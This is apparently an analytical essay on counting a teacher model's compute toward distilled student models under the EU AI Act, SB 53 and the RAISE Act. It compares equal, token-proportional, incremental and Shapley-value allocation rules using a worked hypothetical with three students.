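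Under this test, ordinary synthetic text adds nothing to a student's total. The test leaves out both the generator's training and the generation, so the totals for A, B and C include only their own compute. Erben and colleagues compare such text to human-written data, which developers can also store and reuse. They add that an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote a text or how many drafts its developer rejected. They also want companies that generate their own data to be treated the same as companies that acquire it elsewhere.

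The main difficulty with this position is that the AI Act's introductory text explicitly counts synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission followed the Act on private data.

They also explain why they would not count a generator's training. Even with complete records, it would be very hard to determine how much of that training improved the data, and harder still to convert the improvement into an amount of compute. Dividing a teacher's training according to how much each student benefited would raise the same problem. Complete records are also rare. UltraFeedback, a dataset used to teach models which answers people prefer, draws on 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed their compute.

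### Soft labels and small amounts

The test is harder to apply to soft labels, the probabilities a student learns from in logit distillation. Erben and colleagues list distillation with soft labels as an example of compute that counts. If the teacher no longer changes, they count only the compute it uses to produce the labels. If teacher and student train together and depend on each other, they also count the teacher's training.

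This suits on-policy distillation, where the teacher's scores are tied to one student. It suits stored logits for a fixed body of text less well, because several students can use the same logits. For such logits, the answer to both questions is no, yet the list of examples includes soft labels without distinguishing the two cases. Erben and colleagues describe the treatment of distillation as an unsolved problem.

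Text tailored to one student raises the opposite problem. In the experiments by Kessler and colleagues, the teacher's output depended on the student's current state, so the compute used to generate it appears to count under the second question, even though another developer could reuse the text.

Erben and colleagues also propose that providers should not have to track operations in detail if these together used less than 20 percent of total training compute, although the authorities could still ask for the figures. The threshold comes from comparing two ways of estimating a model's compute, one based on hardware use and the other on parameters and tokens. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, reduces the discrepancy to about 18 percent, which Erben and colleagues rounded up to 20.

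Applying this threshold to shared logits again requires deciding how to divide their compute. Suppose the teacher in the hypothetical case computed logits for 1 trillion tokens of existing text instead of writing new text, which would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If A used the logits for 200 billion of those tokens, its proportional share would be 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 18 percent of its total, and A's developer could leave it out of the detailed records. If the compute for all the logits counted toward A, it would make up 53 percent of A's total, and the developer would have to track it.

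Erben and colleagues build on 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. They considered the guidance a useful starting point, supported by several leading developers, but found that it did not fully address what "cumulative" compute should include.

### Counting everything or only the student's training

Epoch AI's model database uses a simpler rule, which leaves the compute used to generate synthetic data out of training compute. A, B and C would again be assigned only their own compute. The teacher's size and the number of students don't affect a student's figure, but a developer can lower that figure by shifting work from the student to the teacher.

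Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), start from the opposite principle of counting all the compute that went into a model. If the whole pool counted toward each student without exceptions or division, all three would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and shifting work to the teacher would no longer help the developer stay under the threshold. But A would be subject to rules meant for the most advanced models, even though its own compute makes up less than 2 percent of its total. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting a provider above the threshold argue that its model lacks such advanced capabilities, though the provider has to supply the evidence.

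### Definitions in the United States

At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. If only the listed activities count, the total for each of the three students would include only its own compute, but the list is not explicitly exhaustive.

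The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

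The June version does not need to divide the teacher's compute, because it uses the teacher only to decide whether a student might be covered. The teacher in the hypothetical case is far too small to qualify. If the teacher were large enough, coverage would depend on each student's own training cost. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed, training would cost about $250,000 for A, $1 million for B and $5 million for C. Only C would be near the limit. Adding more students would not change these figures.

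### What each rule assigns to the three students

The table applies each rule to the original case, in which the teacher generates text and no student reuses its weights. The figures are in FLOP.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 10²³ test | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| EU guidelines, 10²⁵ test, public data | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| EU guidelines, 10²⁵ test, private data, generation for the student's tokens only | 3.8 × 10²³ | 1.02 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
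| EU guidelines, 10²⁵ test, private data, all generation | 1.18 × 10²⁴ | 1.72 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Erben and colleagues | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| California's SB 53, named activities only | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Counting everything, without exceptions | 1.018 × 10²⁵ | 1.072 × 10²⁵ | 1.36 × 10²⁵ |

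## Dividing in proportion to tokens drawn or outputs used

An equal split assigns student A, which trains on 200 billion teacher tokens, as much of the shared pool as student C, which trains on a trillion. Dividing the pool in proportion to use avoids this. The quantity used to set each student's share is called an allocation key, and tokens are the obvious key because developers already count them. But a student's proportion can mean its share of the total drawn by all the students or its share of what the teacher wrote. These are easy to confuse and give very different results.

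### Share of draws and share of output

A student's share of draws is its own draw divided by the sum of all students' draws. Its share of output is its own draw divided by the number of tokens the teacher produced, which can mean the kept tokens or all generated tokens. In the hypothetical case, the teacher wrote 5 trillion tokens and the developer kept 1 trillion:

| Student | Draw (tokens) | Share of draws | Share of kept output | Share of all generated output |
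|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 billion | 13.3% | 20% | 4% |
| B | 300 billion | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| C | 1,000 billion | 66.7% | 100% | 20% |
| Sum | 1,500 billion | 100% | 150% | 30% |

Applying each percentage to the pool of 10²⁵ FLOP and adding the student's own compute gives these totals, in FLOP:

| Student | By share of draws | By share of kept output | By share of all generated output |
|---|---|---|---|
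| A | 1.51 × 10²⁴ | 2.18 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| B | 2.72 × 10²⁴ | 3.72 × 10²⁴ | 1.32 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 1.027 × 10²⁵ | 1.36 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |

Shares of draws always add up to 100 percent. Shares of kept output add up to 150 percent because the students' data overlap, so the 200 billion tokens that all three use count three times. Shares of all generated output add up to 30 percent because no student trains on the 4 trillion discarded tokens. C used 20 percent of all generated output, but it does not follow that C should be assigned 20 percent of the pool. Applying that rule to all three students would leave 70 percent of the pool unassigned.

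The choice also determines whether C crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. C crosses it if the compute is divided by share of draws or by share of kept output, but not if it is divided by share of all generated output or split equally.

Dividing by tokens suits generation compute better than teacher training compute. In the compute formula of Busbridge and colleagues, generation compute grows with the number of tokens, so students that need more tokens cause more of it. Training the teacher takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP however many tokens the students draw. Since training makes up 90 percent of the pool, dividing the whole pool by tokens mostly divides compute that the tokens did not cause. The argument for doing it anyway is that whoever uses more of a shared resource should be assigned more of the compute that went into it. This is a convention, and another basis for the division could be just as defensible.

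### A teacher that also serves customers

Many teachers are also commercial products. Suppose the teacher generates another 95 trillion tokens for paying customers, bringing its output to 100 trillion. C's trillion tokens are now 1 percent of the output, so C is assigned 9 × 10²² FLOP of the teacher's training. When only the three students shared that training, C's share was 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 67 times as much.

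The pool excludes the 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to generate the customers' tokens, because that compute is unrelated to the students. The 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate the students' data still has to be divided among them. If C's share is two thirds, its total is 4.36 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

The 1 percent figure leaves out discarded text. The teacher generated 5 trillion tokens to produce the students' data, or 5 percent of its output. If we also assign the discarded text to the students, in proportion to the tokens they drew, C's share of teacher training rises to 3.3 percent, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

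An inventory count should include the customers in the denominator, because the teacher's training served them too. Leaving them out would assign their share of the training energy to the three students. Including them is harder to justify in a threshold count. C's total falls by more than half when customers pay to use its teacher, even though C's parameters, training data and abilities stay the same. A company could therefore lower its students' totals by selling access to their teacher. The result also depends on the date of the calculation, because customers keep using the teacher after C is finished.

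### What counts as one token

The European Commission's guidelines describe a model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. They count this as about 10 trillion training tokens, which is right for the model's own compute because every pass uses the same amount. But if a teacher had generated those 61 billion tokens, it would have done so only once, so counting repeats would multiply the number of tokens drawn by 164 without any extra work by the teacher.

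Counting repeats would also let one student's extra passes change another student's total. Suppose A makes five passes over its 200 billion teacher tokens and trains on less ordinary text, so that its own compute stays the same. With repeats counted, A's draw rises to a trillion tokens, and A and C each have 43.5 percent of all draws. C's total falls to 7.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, although nothing about C or its teacher has changed. Counting each token once would keep A's draw at 200 billion tokens and leave C's total unchanged.

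Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Suppose the teacher instead writes four close paraphrases of every text that A uses. This takes only 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but A's draw again rises to a trillion tokens, and its share of the pool grows by about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rule could count similar texts as one, but someone would have to decide how similar they must be, and developers often have good reasons to train on rewritten text. It is simpler to assign A the compute used to write the paraphrases and leave them out of its draw.

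Rewriting can also shorten text. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a teacher took about 348 hours on H100 chips to answer 345,383 questions with written-out reasoning. Two other models then took another 76 hours to shorten the 283,335 correct answers. A student trained on the shortened answers draws fewer tokens than one trained on the originals, even though its data used more compute. The compute used to produce the data is large enough to matter, since training all 55 students in the study took only 281 hours.

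Discarded outputs cause a similar problem when rejection rates differ. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no fixed amount of compute per kept sample, since a developer may keep the best of 10 answers or the best of 100. Suppose the 200 billion tokens that all three students use are difficult mathematics, for which the developer kept 1 of every 20 tokens generated. The other 800 billion are routine text, for which it kept 4 of every 5. The teacher then generated 4 trillion tokens for the mathematics and 1 trillion for the routine text.

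Weighting each kept token by the number of tokens generated to obtain it raises A's share of the generation compute from 13.3 to 30.5 percent and lowers C's from 66.7 to 38.1 percent. If teacher training is still divided in proportion to unweighted draws, C's total becomes 9.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, so whether a legal duty applies to C would depend on how the developer filtered some mathematics.

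*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tracked the teacher's total compute separately from the number of tokens kept, and shows that the two can change by different proportions. It studies AI agents, which complete tasks in many steps. The teacher takes over the student's unfinished attempts, and the student then trains on the teacher's continuations. In one comparison, the researchers used the teacher only where the student had failed and kept only the continuations that succeeded. This reduced the number of kept tokens by 47 to 55 percent but the teacher's compute by only 27 to 42 percent, with no loss of accuracy. Rejecting an attempt saves the teacher's compute only if it happens before the teacher generates a continuation.

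The gap between tokens drawn and tokens used can be much larger in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text written by the student. *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter* (2026) describes a method that trains on only 5 percent of the scored tokens, which it chooses after the teacher has processed the whole text. Counting only the tokens used in training would understate the teacher's work by a factor of 20, so the study counts the exact length of every input sent to the teacher. Only one student can use these scores, so the compute spent producing them does not need to be divided. The compute spent training the teacher does, and dividing it in proportion to tokens would require choosing between the tokens the teacher processed and the tokens each student trained on.

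### Logits and long prompts

A student may receive the teacher's logits as well as, or instead of, text. Lambert and Luccioni stored the 100 highest logits for every token. These logits and their token numbers take at least a hundred times as much space as one token of text, so an allocation key based on stored data would weight logits far more heavily than text. But a key based on compute would treat the two almost equally, because storing the logits and writing text used about the same energy in their tests.

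The students' results don't justify weighting logits more heavily either, because students trained on text scored slightly higher at every size. Counting all tokens equally seems reasonable in both cases.

Some tokens require work from two teachers. In one setup in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), one teacher helps write the text and a second scores every token. Each teacher therefore needs its own compute pool, and the same token counts toward the student's draw from both.

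Counting only written tokens leaves out the work of processing long prompts. Each new prompt token takes a forward pass, just as a written token does. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), one model working on customer-service tasks read about 45,900 tokens per task and wrote only about 2,300. Agents read so much because the prompt at each step usually includes everything that happened before. Caching stores the work done on text the model has already processed, so reading that text again takes much less compute.

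*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* estimates the price of using a teacher through another company's interface as follows:

input price × new input tokens
+ cached price × cached input tokens
+ output price × output tokens

Output tokens typically cost four to five times as much as new input tokens, and cached tokens about a tenth as much. For the customer-service task, with output at five times the input price, reading would account for 80 percent of the price without caching and 28 percent with full caching. By the simple compute formula, reading would account for 95 percent of the work without caching and almost none with full caching. Dividing by price can therefore give different shares from dividing by compute, even with the same token counts.

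The most accurate token count for estimating generation compute includes all new input and all output, including output the developer discards. The number of tokens a student draws is easier to measure but only approximates the teacher's compute.

### Dividing by capability gained

A token count does not measure how useful the tokens were. DeepSeek's whole sample set, at about 4.3 billion tokens, would be 0.4 percent of the kept text in the hypothetical case. If a student drew 5,000 samples of the same average length, its share of draws would be about 0.002 percent, or 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP of the pool, no matter how much the samples improved the student.

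Small amounts of compute can have large effects. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45 to 68 percent after training on synthetic data. This took about 2 percent of the model's original training compute. Training on a lot of teacher text can also have little effect. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that the advantage of distillation shrank as the amount of training data grew. Mixing in noisy synthetic samples helped only a little because they diluted the better data, so the researchers used them as a warm-up before the main training.

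An alternative is to divide the pool by what each student gained:

share = student's gain ÷ sum of all students' gains

A student's gain is its score with the teacher's text minus the score it would have had without it. If the text raises A's average benchmark score by 6 points, B's by 4 and C's by 2, A would bear half of the pool, B a third and C a sixth. This pattern of gains is plausible, since *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* found smaller gains for larger students on translation, summarization and science questions.

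Gains can also be measured as compute saved. Busbridge and colleagues compared the compute that distillation and ordinary training need to produce students of the same quality. If the teacher's text reduces the compute each student needs by the same factor, the savings are proportional to the students' compute, and the shares are 4, 16 and 80 percent.

| Student | Total by benchmark points gained (FLOP) | Total by compute saved (FLOP) |
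|---|---|---|
| A | 5.18 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| B | 4.05 × 10²⁴ | 2.32 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 5.27 × 10²⁴ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ |

Both columns divide the pool by benefit, but C's share is five times as large in the second. Busbridge and colleagues add that efficiency gains may be greater for larger students, which would increase C's share further. So which students benefit more, small or large, depends on whether benefit means a higher score or less compute for the same score.

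Measured gains can also be close to zero or negative. In Lambert and Luccioni's tests, training on logits instead of the original answers raised the smallest student's score by 0.01 and clearly lowered the scores of the two larger ones. If negative gains count as zero, the smallest student is assigned all of the teacher's compute because of a gain that could easily be noise. If they count as negative, the gains sum to less than zero and the formula no longer gives meaningful shares.

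Measuring a gain also requires a second version of the student, trained without the teacher. For C, this would take another 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could instead estimate that version's performance from smaller runs, but the division would then depend on a forecast.

Estimating compute from capability also faces the two objections that Erben and colleagues raise against counting a generator's training. The first is that nobody can reliably tell how much of that training improved the data. A student may improve because the teacher is good, the prompts were well chosen or a filter removed bad answers, and these causes are hard to separate.

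The second objection is that a measured improvement still does not correspond to any particular amount of compute. Training the language model Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would count only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for this step. At the original model's average compute per point, a three-point gain would correspond to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 4,000 times as much.

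A capability key partly avoids the second objection. The pool is already known in FLOP, so the key requires only the students' relative gains. But it still treats a point gained by A as equal to a point gained by C, although moving from 40 to 41 percent on a benchmark may be much easier than moving from 90 to 91. The first objection applies in full. A capability key is therefore better suited to negotiations within a company, where the parties can agree on a benchmark in advance, than to a legal count.

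### Records inside one company

To calculate each student's share of the tokens drawn, a company needs to know which teacher tokens each student trained on, so it has to record the dataset version and any filtering or sampling. It also needs a list of every student, including unreleased training runs if those count. To calculate the pool of compute to be divided, it needs the teacher's training compute and the compute for each generation run, including discarded outputs. If shares are based on all of the teacher's output, it also needs the number of tokens the teacher generated for everyone else.

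Lambert and Luccioni's measurement protocol covers much of this by logging time, tokens and energy separately for each stage, from preparing the data to testing the student. They also recommend publishing stored teacher outputs with the generation settings, the license and the measured energy used to produce them. Developers should report energy both for the student alone and for the whole process, and state how many times they assume the outputs will be reused. With this record, a later user could calculate a share without asking the original developer.

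Many research papers report too little to divide a teacher's compute this way. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* reports 16.42 GPU-hours for training a student with its own method, compared with 18.75 and 36.88 for two alternatives. The paper states that these figures exclude the compute used to prepare the teacher. Its method uses only 2.33 GPU-hours less than the nearest alternative, so if that alternative needs no prepared teacher, adding even a small share of the preparation compute could reverse the ranking.

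The documents that Erben and colleagues would have providers keep for the authorities also fall short, because they don't show which other models used the same data. The documents cover the chips used, their efficiency, the length of training, the model's design and the method of estimating compute, which is enough to check the compute of a single training run.

The company has to keep its list of students up to date, since each new student changes the shares of the earlier ones.

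### A teacher behind another company's interface

Developers often use a teacher through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send prompts to another company's model and pay by the token. The information needed for a share is then split between the two companies:

| Quantity | Student's developer | Teacher's company |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens bought | Known | Known |
| Tokens kept and used for training | Known | Unknown |
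| All tokens the teacher wrote | Unknown | Known |
| Draws of all students | Unknown | Unknown |
| Teacher's size and training compute | Usually unknown | Known |

The student's developer knows the numerator of both shares, and the teacher's company knows the denominator for the share of output, so together they could calculate that share. Neither knows the denominator for the share of draws, because the teacher's company cannot see which customers train models on the teacher's text. A share of draws is practical inside one company but hardly possible for a teacher sold to the public.

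The student's developer can still estimate generation compute from token counts, and an upper limit on the teacher's size can be enough when the number of tokens is small. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract rules from an expert model's recorded work, then used the rules to build a program that assists smaller models. The researchers logged 286,647 input tokens and 47,185 output tokens for the extraction, but left its compute out of the total because the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not public. The omission makes little difference, because even if the model used a trillion parameters on every token, processing those tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2 percent of the 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP reported for producing the program.

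Developers can also estimate compute from price. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) accepts estimates based on the market value of compute when a developer queries a closed model. It compares this to financial accounting, where companies estimate the fair value of assets that have no exact price. Regulators could publish approved methods and acceptable error margins.

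Such estimates can be very rough. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that one training example made with a common method and Claude Sonnet 3.7 costs about $0.52, so ten thousand would cost about $5,200. If an H100 chip costs $2 per hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, $5,200 buys about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. But if half the price is profit and the chips reach only 10 percent of their peak speed when generating text, the estimate falls to about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an eighth as much. The price may also recover part of the cost of training the teacher, so it does not measure generation compute alone.

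The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin for estimates, but providers must document the method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin applies to the model's total, so a large error in a small component is acceptable. C's total is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with all the generation compute and 3.6 × 10²⁴ without it. The difference is 28 percent of the lower figure, just inside the margin. The provider could not deliberately leave out the generation compute, since the estimate must reflect its best judgement, but even a very poor estimate of it would be acceptable. A has much less compute of its own. Its total is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP with only the generation compute for its own tokens and 1.8 × 10²³ without it, so leaving it out would put the estimate far outside the margin.

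Casper and colleagues also want developers to produce itemized reports that justify each estimate and exemption, so that an auditor can check them. Teacher compute would then appear on a separate line, and a regulator could replace a company's allocation key with a different one without repeating the whole calculation. They propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because a developer that buys outputs may not know how much compute produced them but always knows what it paid.

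### Users missing from the denominator

Dividing a teacher's compute by draws gives correct shares only if every student is counted, and some developers have reasons to hide their use. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of training models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, using resellers that hide users' identities and subscriptions shared among teams of developers. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

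China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The advisory gives no token count for any particular student, so nobody could calculate a share from it even if every accusation were true.

Covert copying is hard to detect because developers with legitimate purposes send the same kinds of requests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). But *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies a finished student's likely teacher by comparing recurring sentence patterns in the two models' outputs. The method needs only text from the models, and it still worked on publicly released students that had gone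 through further training. It could add a missing student to the list, but it does not measure how many tokens that student drew.

The effect on C depends on the size of the missing draw. The true sum of draws in the hypothetical case is 1.5 trillion tokens if there are no hidden students:

| Sum of all draws | C's share of draws | C's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 trillion (B left out by mistake) | 83.3% | 1.19 × 10²⁵ |
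| 1.5 trillion | 66.7% | 1.027 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.505 trillion (hidden draw of 5 billion) | 66.4% | 1.024 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.5625 trillion (hidden draw of 62.5 billion) | 64% | 1.00 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 trillion (hidden draw of 500 billion) | 50% | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |

A hidden draw of a few billion tokens, the scale the advisory describes, would barely change C's total. But C's total is so close to the threshold that a hidden draw of 62.5 billion tokens, about 4 percent of the recorded sum, would lower it to the threshold. That error would fall within the 30 percent margin, because C's total stays within 30 percent of 1.027 × 10²⁵ FLOP for any sum of draws between about 1.03 and 2.79 trillion tokens.

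Hidden users have much less effect on a share of all output, because the teacher's company counts every token its model generates, including those used covertly. If the company's count of 100 trillion tokens were 10 trillion too low, correcting it would reduce C's part of teacher training only from 9 × 10²² to 8.2 × 10²² FLOP. The hidden students' totals would still be unknown, because only their developers know how many of the tokens they used. For freely downloadable datasets, even the number of users is usually unknown.

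## How the order of use changes the shares

Developers rarely train all of a teacher's students at once. A developer may train A in spring, B in autumn and C a year later, long after it has used the teacher's compute. A division rule can follow this order and assign each student only the compute it adds. It can also ignore the order and recalculate every share when a new student appears, or average over all possible orders. In the hypothetical case, the choice between these rules determines whether C crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

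### Charging each student for what it adds

Under the incremental rule, a student's share is the compute it adds to the pool, given the students that came before it. Training the teacher takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and every billion kept tokens takes another 10²¹. If A comes first, it needs the teacher and 200 billion tokens, so its share is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. B reuses those tokens and needs 100 billion more, which adds 10²³. C needs a further 700 billion, which adds 7 × 10²³. If C comes first instead, its share is the whole 10²⁵, and A and B add nothing. With each student's own compute included, the totals in FLOP are:

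| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9.38 × 10²⁴ | 8.2 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A, C, B | 9.38 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| B first | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.002 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| C first | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.36 × 10²⁵ |

A's total is 52 times as large when A comes first as when it comes later. All three students stay below the threshold only if A comes first.

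These figures assume that the teacher writes text only when a student needs it. If the teacher writes all the text in advance, the developer has spent the whole 10²⁵ FLOP before the first student trains. Charging all of it to A would bring A's total to 1.018 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar surplus in servers in *Towards Game-Theoretic Approaches to Attributing Carbon in Cloud Data Centers*. They suggest that if an operator buys a 48-core processor and its users never need more than 42 cores, the carbon from making the other six should be charged to the operator, who chose to buy them. By the same reasoning, the 8 × 10²³ FLOP that A does not need would stay with the developer until another student used the text.

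The main argument for the incremental rule is that it assigns compute according to the decisions that caused its use. A developer that trains a teacher for A uses 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether or not it later trains C. Training C would then add 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for C itself and 7 × 10²³ for new text. A planner who wants to know how much energy C will add needs this sum, whereas an equal or proportional share would include energy the developer has already used. The rule is also practical, because a student's share is known when it trains and never changes.

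It works especially well when the teacher was already a product before it was used to train other models. DeepSeek, for example, had already used its base model to make V3 before it made the distilled models. If the teacher in the hypothetical case counts as its own first user, its 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute is counted only in its own total. A, B and C, in that order, then have totals of 3.8 × 10²³, 8.2 × 10²³ and 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These are close to the totals under the European Commission's rule for private data, which also leaves out the parent model's training compute.

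The main objection is that identical students get different figures. Suppose a student D has the same size, data and abilities as C. If C comes first and D comes last, C's total is 1.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP and D's is 3.6 × 10²⁴, so the legal duty applies only to C. Compute is meant to be a proxy for capability, which doesn't depend on the date of training.

A developer can also choose the order. Training A first is enough to keep all three students below the threshold, and training a throwaway model first would work even better. A model with 10 million parameters, trained on a billion teacher tokens, uses 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of its own compute. As the first student, it would be assigned 9.001 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the pool and stay below the threshold, and the developer would never have to release it. Even an honest developer may not know which student came first. DeepSeek released its six distilled models together,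 and the order could differ depending on whether it is based on when training began, when training ended or when the models were released.

When several companies share a teacher, the rule rewards waiting. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt factory whose cost per shirt falls as orders accumulate. Early customers pay more, so each customer has a reason to let the others order first. A company that needs a teacher would likewise prefer to be the second to use it.

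### When a new student changes the old totals

The proportional rule avoids these problems by ignoring the order, but the developer must then recalculate the shares for each new student. Suppose D arrives after A, B and C and trains on the same 1,000 billion tokens as C. The pool stays at 10²⁵ FLOP because the text already exists, but the sum of draws rises from 1.5 to 2.5 trillion. If D also has the same own compute as C, the totals in FLOP are:

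| Student | Before D | After D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.51 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²³ |
| B | 2.72 × 10²⁴ | 1.92 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 1.027 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| D | – | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

C drops below the threshold although nothing about C has changed. By then its provider may already have assessed the model's risks and begun reporting incidents. If the provider's duties lapse, a company can escape them by training another model, and it has a reason to delay expensive safety work until then. If they continue, they apply to C but not to D, although the two models are alike and now have the same total compute.

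A regulator could instead fix each share on the day of release. In the order A, B, C, with text written as needed, A's share would be all of the 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP spent by then, B's would be 60 percent of 9.3 × 10²⁴, and C's would be two thirds of 10²⁵. These shares add up to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the pool. D's share would be 40 percent, so C would be above the threshold and D below it, as can also happen under the incremental rule.

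Recalculation can also raise a student's total. Suppose D and another student, E, do not use the existing text but share 100 billion new tokens, and the teacher had to generate 20 trillion tokens to obtain them. That adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the pool but only 200 billion tokens to the draws, so C's total rises to 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP because of text C never used. Keeping a separate pool for each dataset, and sharing only teacher training among all five students, would instead lower C's total to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Zhang and colleagues require in general that a user's share never rise as others join, though it may fall, because otherwise nobody could safely agree to join early.

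### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a division in 1953 that starts from incremental costs but does not depend on the actual order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it with a group that forms in random order, every order being equally likely. The Shapley value of a member is the amount that member adds on average. For a shared cost, this gives:

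share of a student = average over all orders of (cost with the student and those before it − cost with only those before it)

Three students can be placed in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. In the other four it adds nothing, because an earlier student, B or C, already accounts for everything A uses. A's share is 2 × 9.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 6, or 3.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same calculation gives 3.12 × 10²⁴ for B and 3.82 × 10²⁴ for C, and the three shares add up to the pool.

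Listing every order is impractical when there are many students, but there is a shortcut when users' needs are nested. A runway is the standard example, since one long enough for the largest aircraft also serves all the smaller ones. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) shows that when a group's cost depends only on its largest user, a rule others had already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. The rule divides the runway into sections and splits the cost of each section equally among the aircraft that need it.

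The students' needs are nested in the same way, because C uses all of B's tokens and B uses all of A's:

| Part of the pool | Compute (FLOP) | Needed by | Share of each (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher training | 9 × 10²⁴ | A, B, C | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| First 200 billion tokens | 2 × 10²³ | A, B, C | 6.67 × 10²² |
| Next 100 billion tokens | 10²³ | B, C | 5 × 10²² |
| Last 700 billion tokens | 7 × 10²³ | C | 7 × 10²³ |

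Generation compute therefore splits into 6.67 × 10²² FLOP for A, 1.17 × 10²³ for B and 8.17 × 10²³ for C. Adding teacher training and each model's own compute gives totals of 3.25 × 10²⁴, 3.84 × 10²⁴ and 7.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP. C is now well below the threshold, whereas it was just above it under the proportional rule.

The difference comes entirely from teacher training. The proportional rule assigns C two thirds of the teacher's training compute, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the airport rule assigns it one third. The airport rule assigns C a larger share of the generation compute than the proportional rule does, because no other model uses the last 700 billion tokens.

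The shortcut also works when the students' data overlap without being nested. The developer divides the compute for each token equally among the students that train on it. This requires a record of which students trained on which tokens, but the developer doesn't need to list the possible orders of use.

### Which conditions fit a shared teacher

Shapley's main argument for his average was that no other division meets a short list of conditions. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the list in compact form, and written out separately it has four items:

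1. The shares add up to the total cost.
2. A user that never adds any cost pays nothing.
3. Two users that always add the same cost pay the same.
4. If the total is the sum of two costs, each user's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

Condition 1 makes the rule exhaustive. This matters for an inventory count but isn't obviously necessary for a threshold count, where nobody adds the students' figures together.

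Condition 2 exempts only students that never add any compute. A student that uses a single teacher token could not have been trained the same way without the teacher, so its share of the teacher's training compute is as large as C's. The proportional rule would assign it almost none of that compute.

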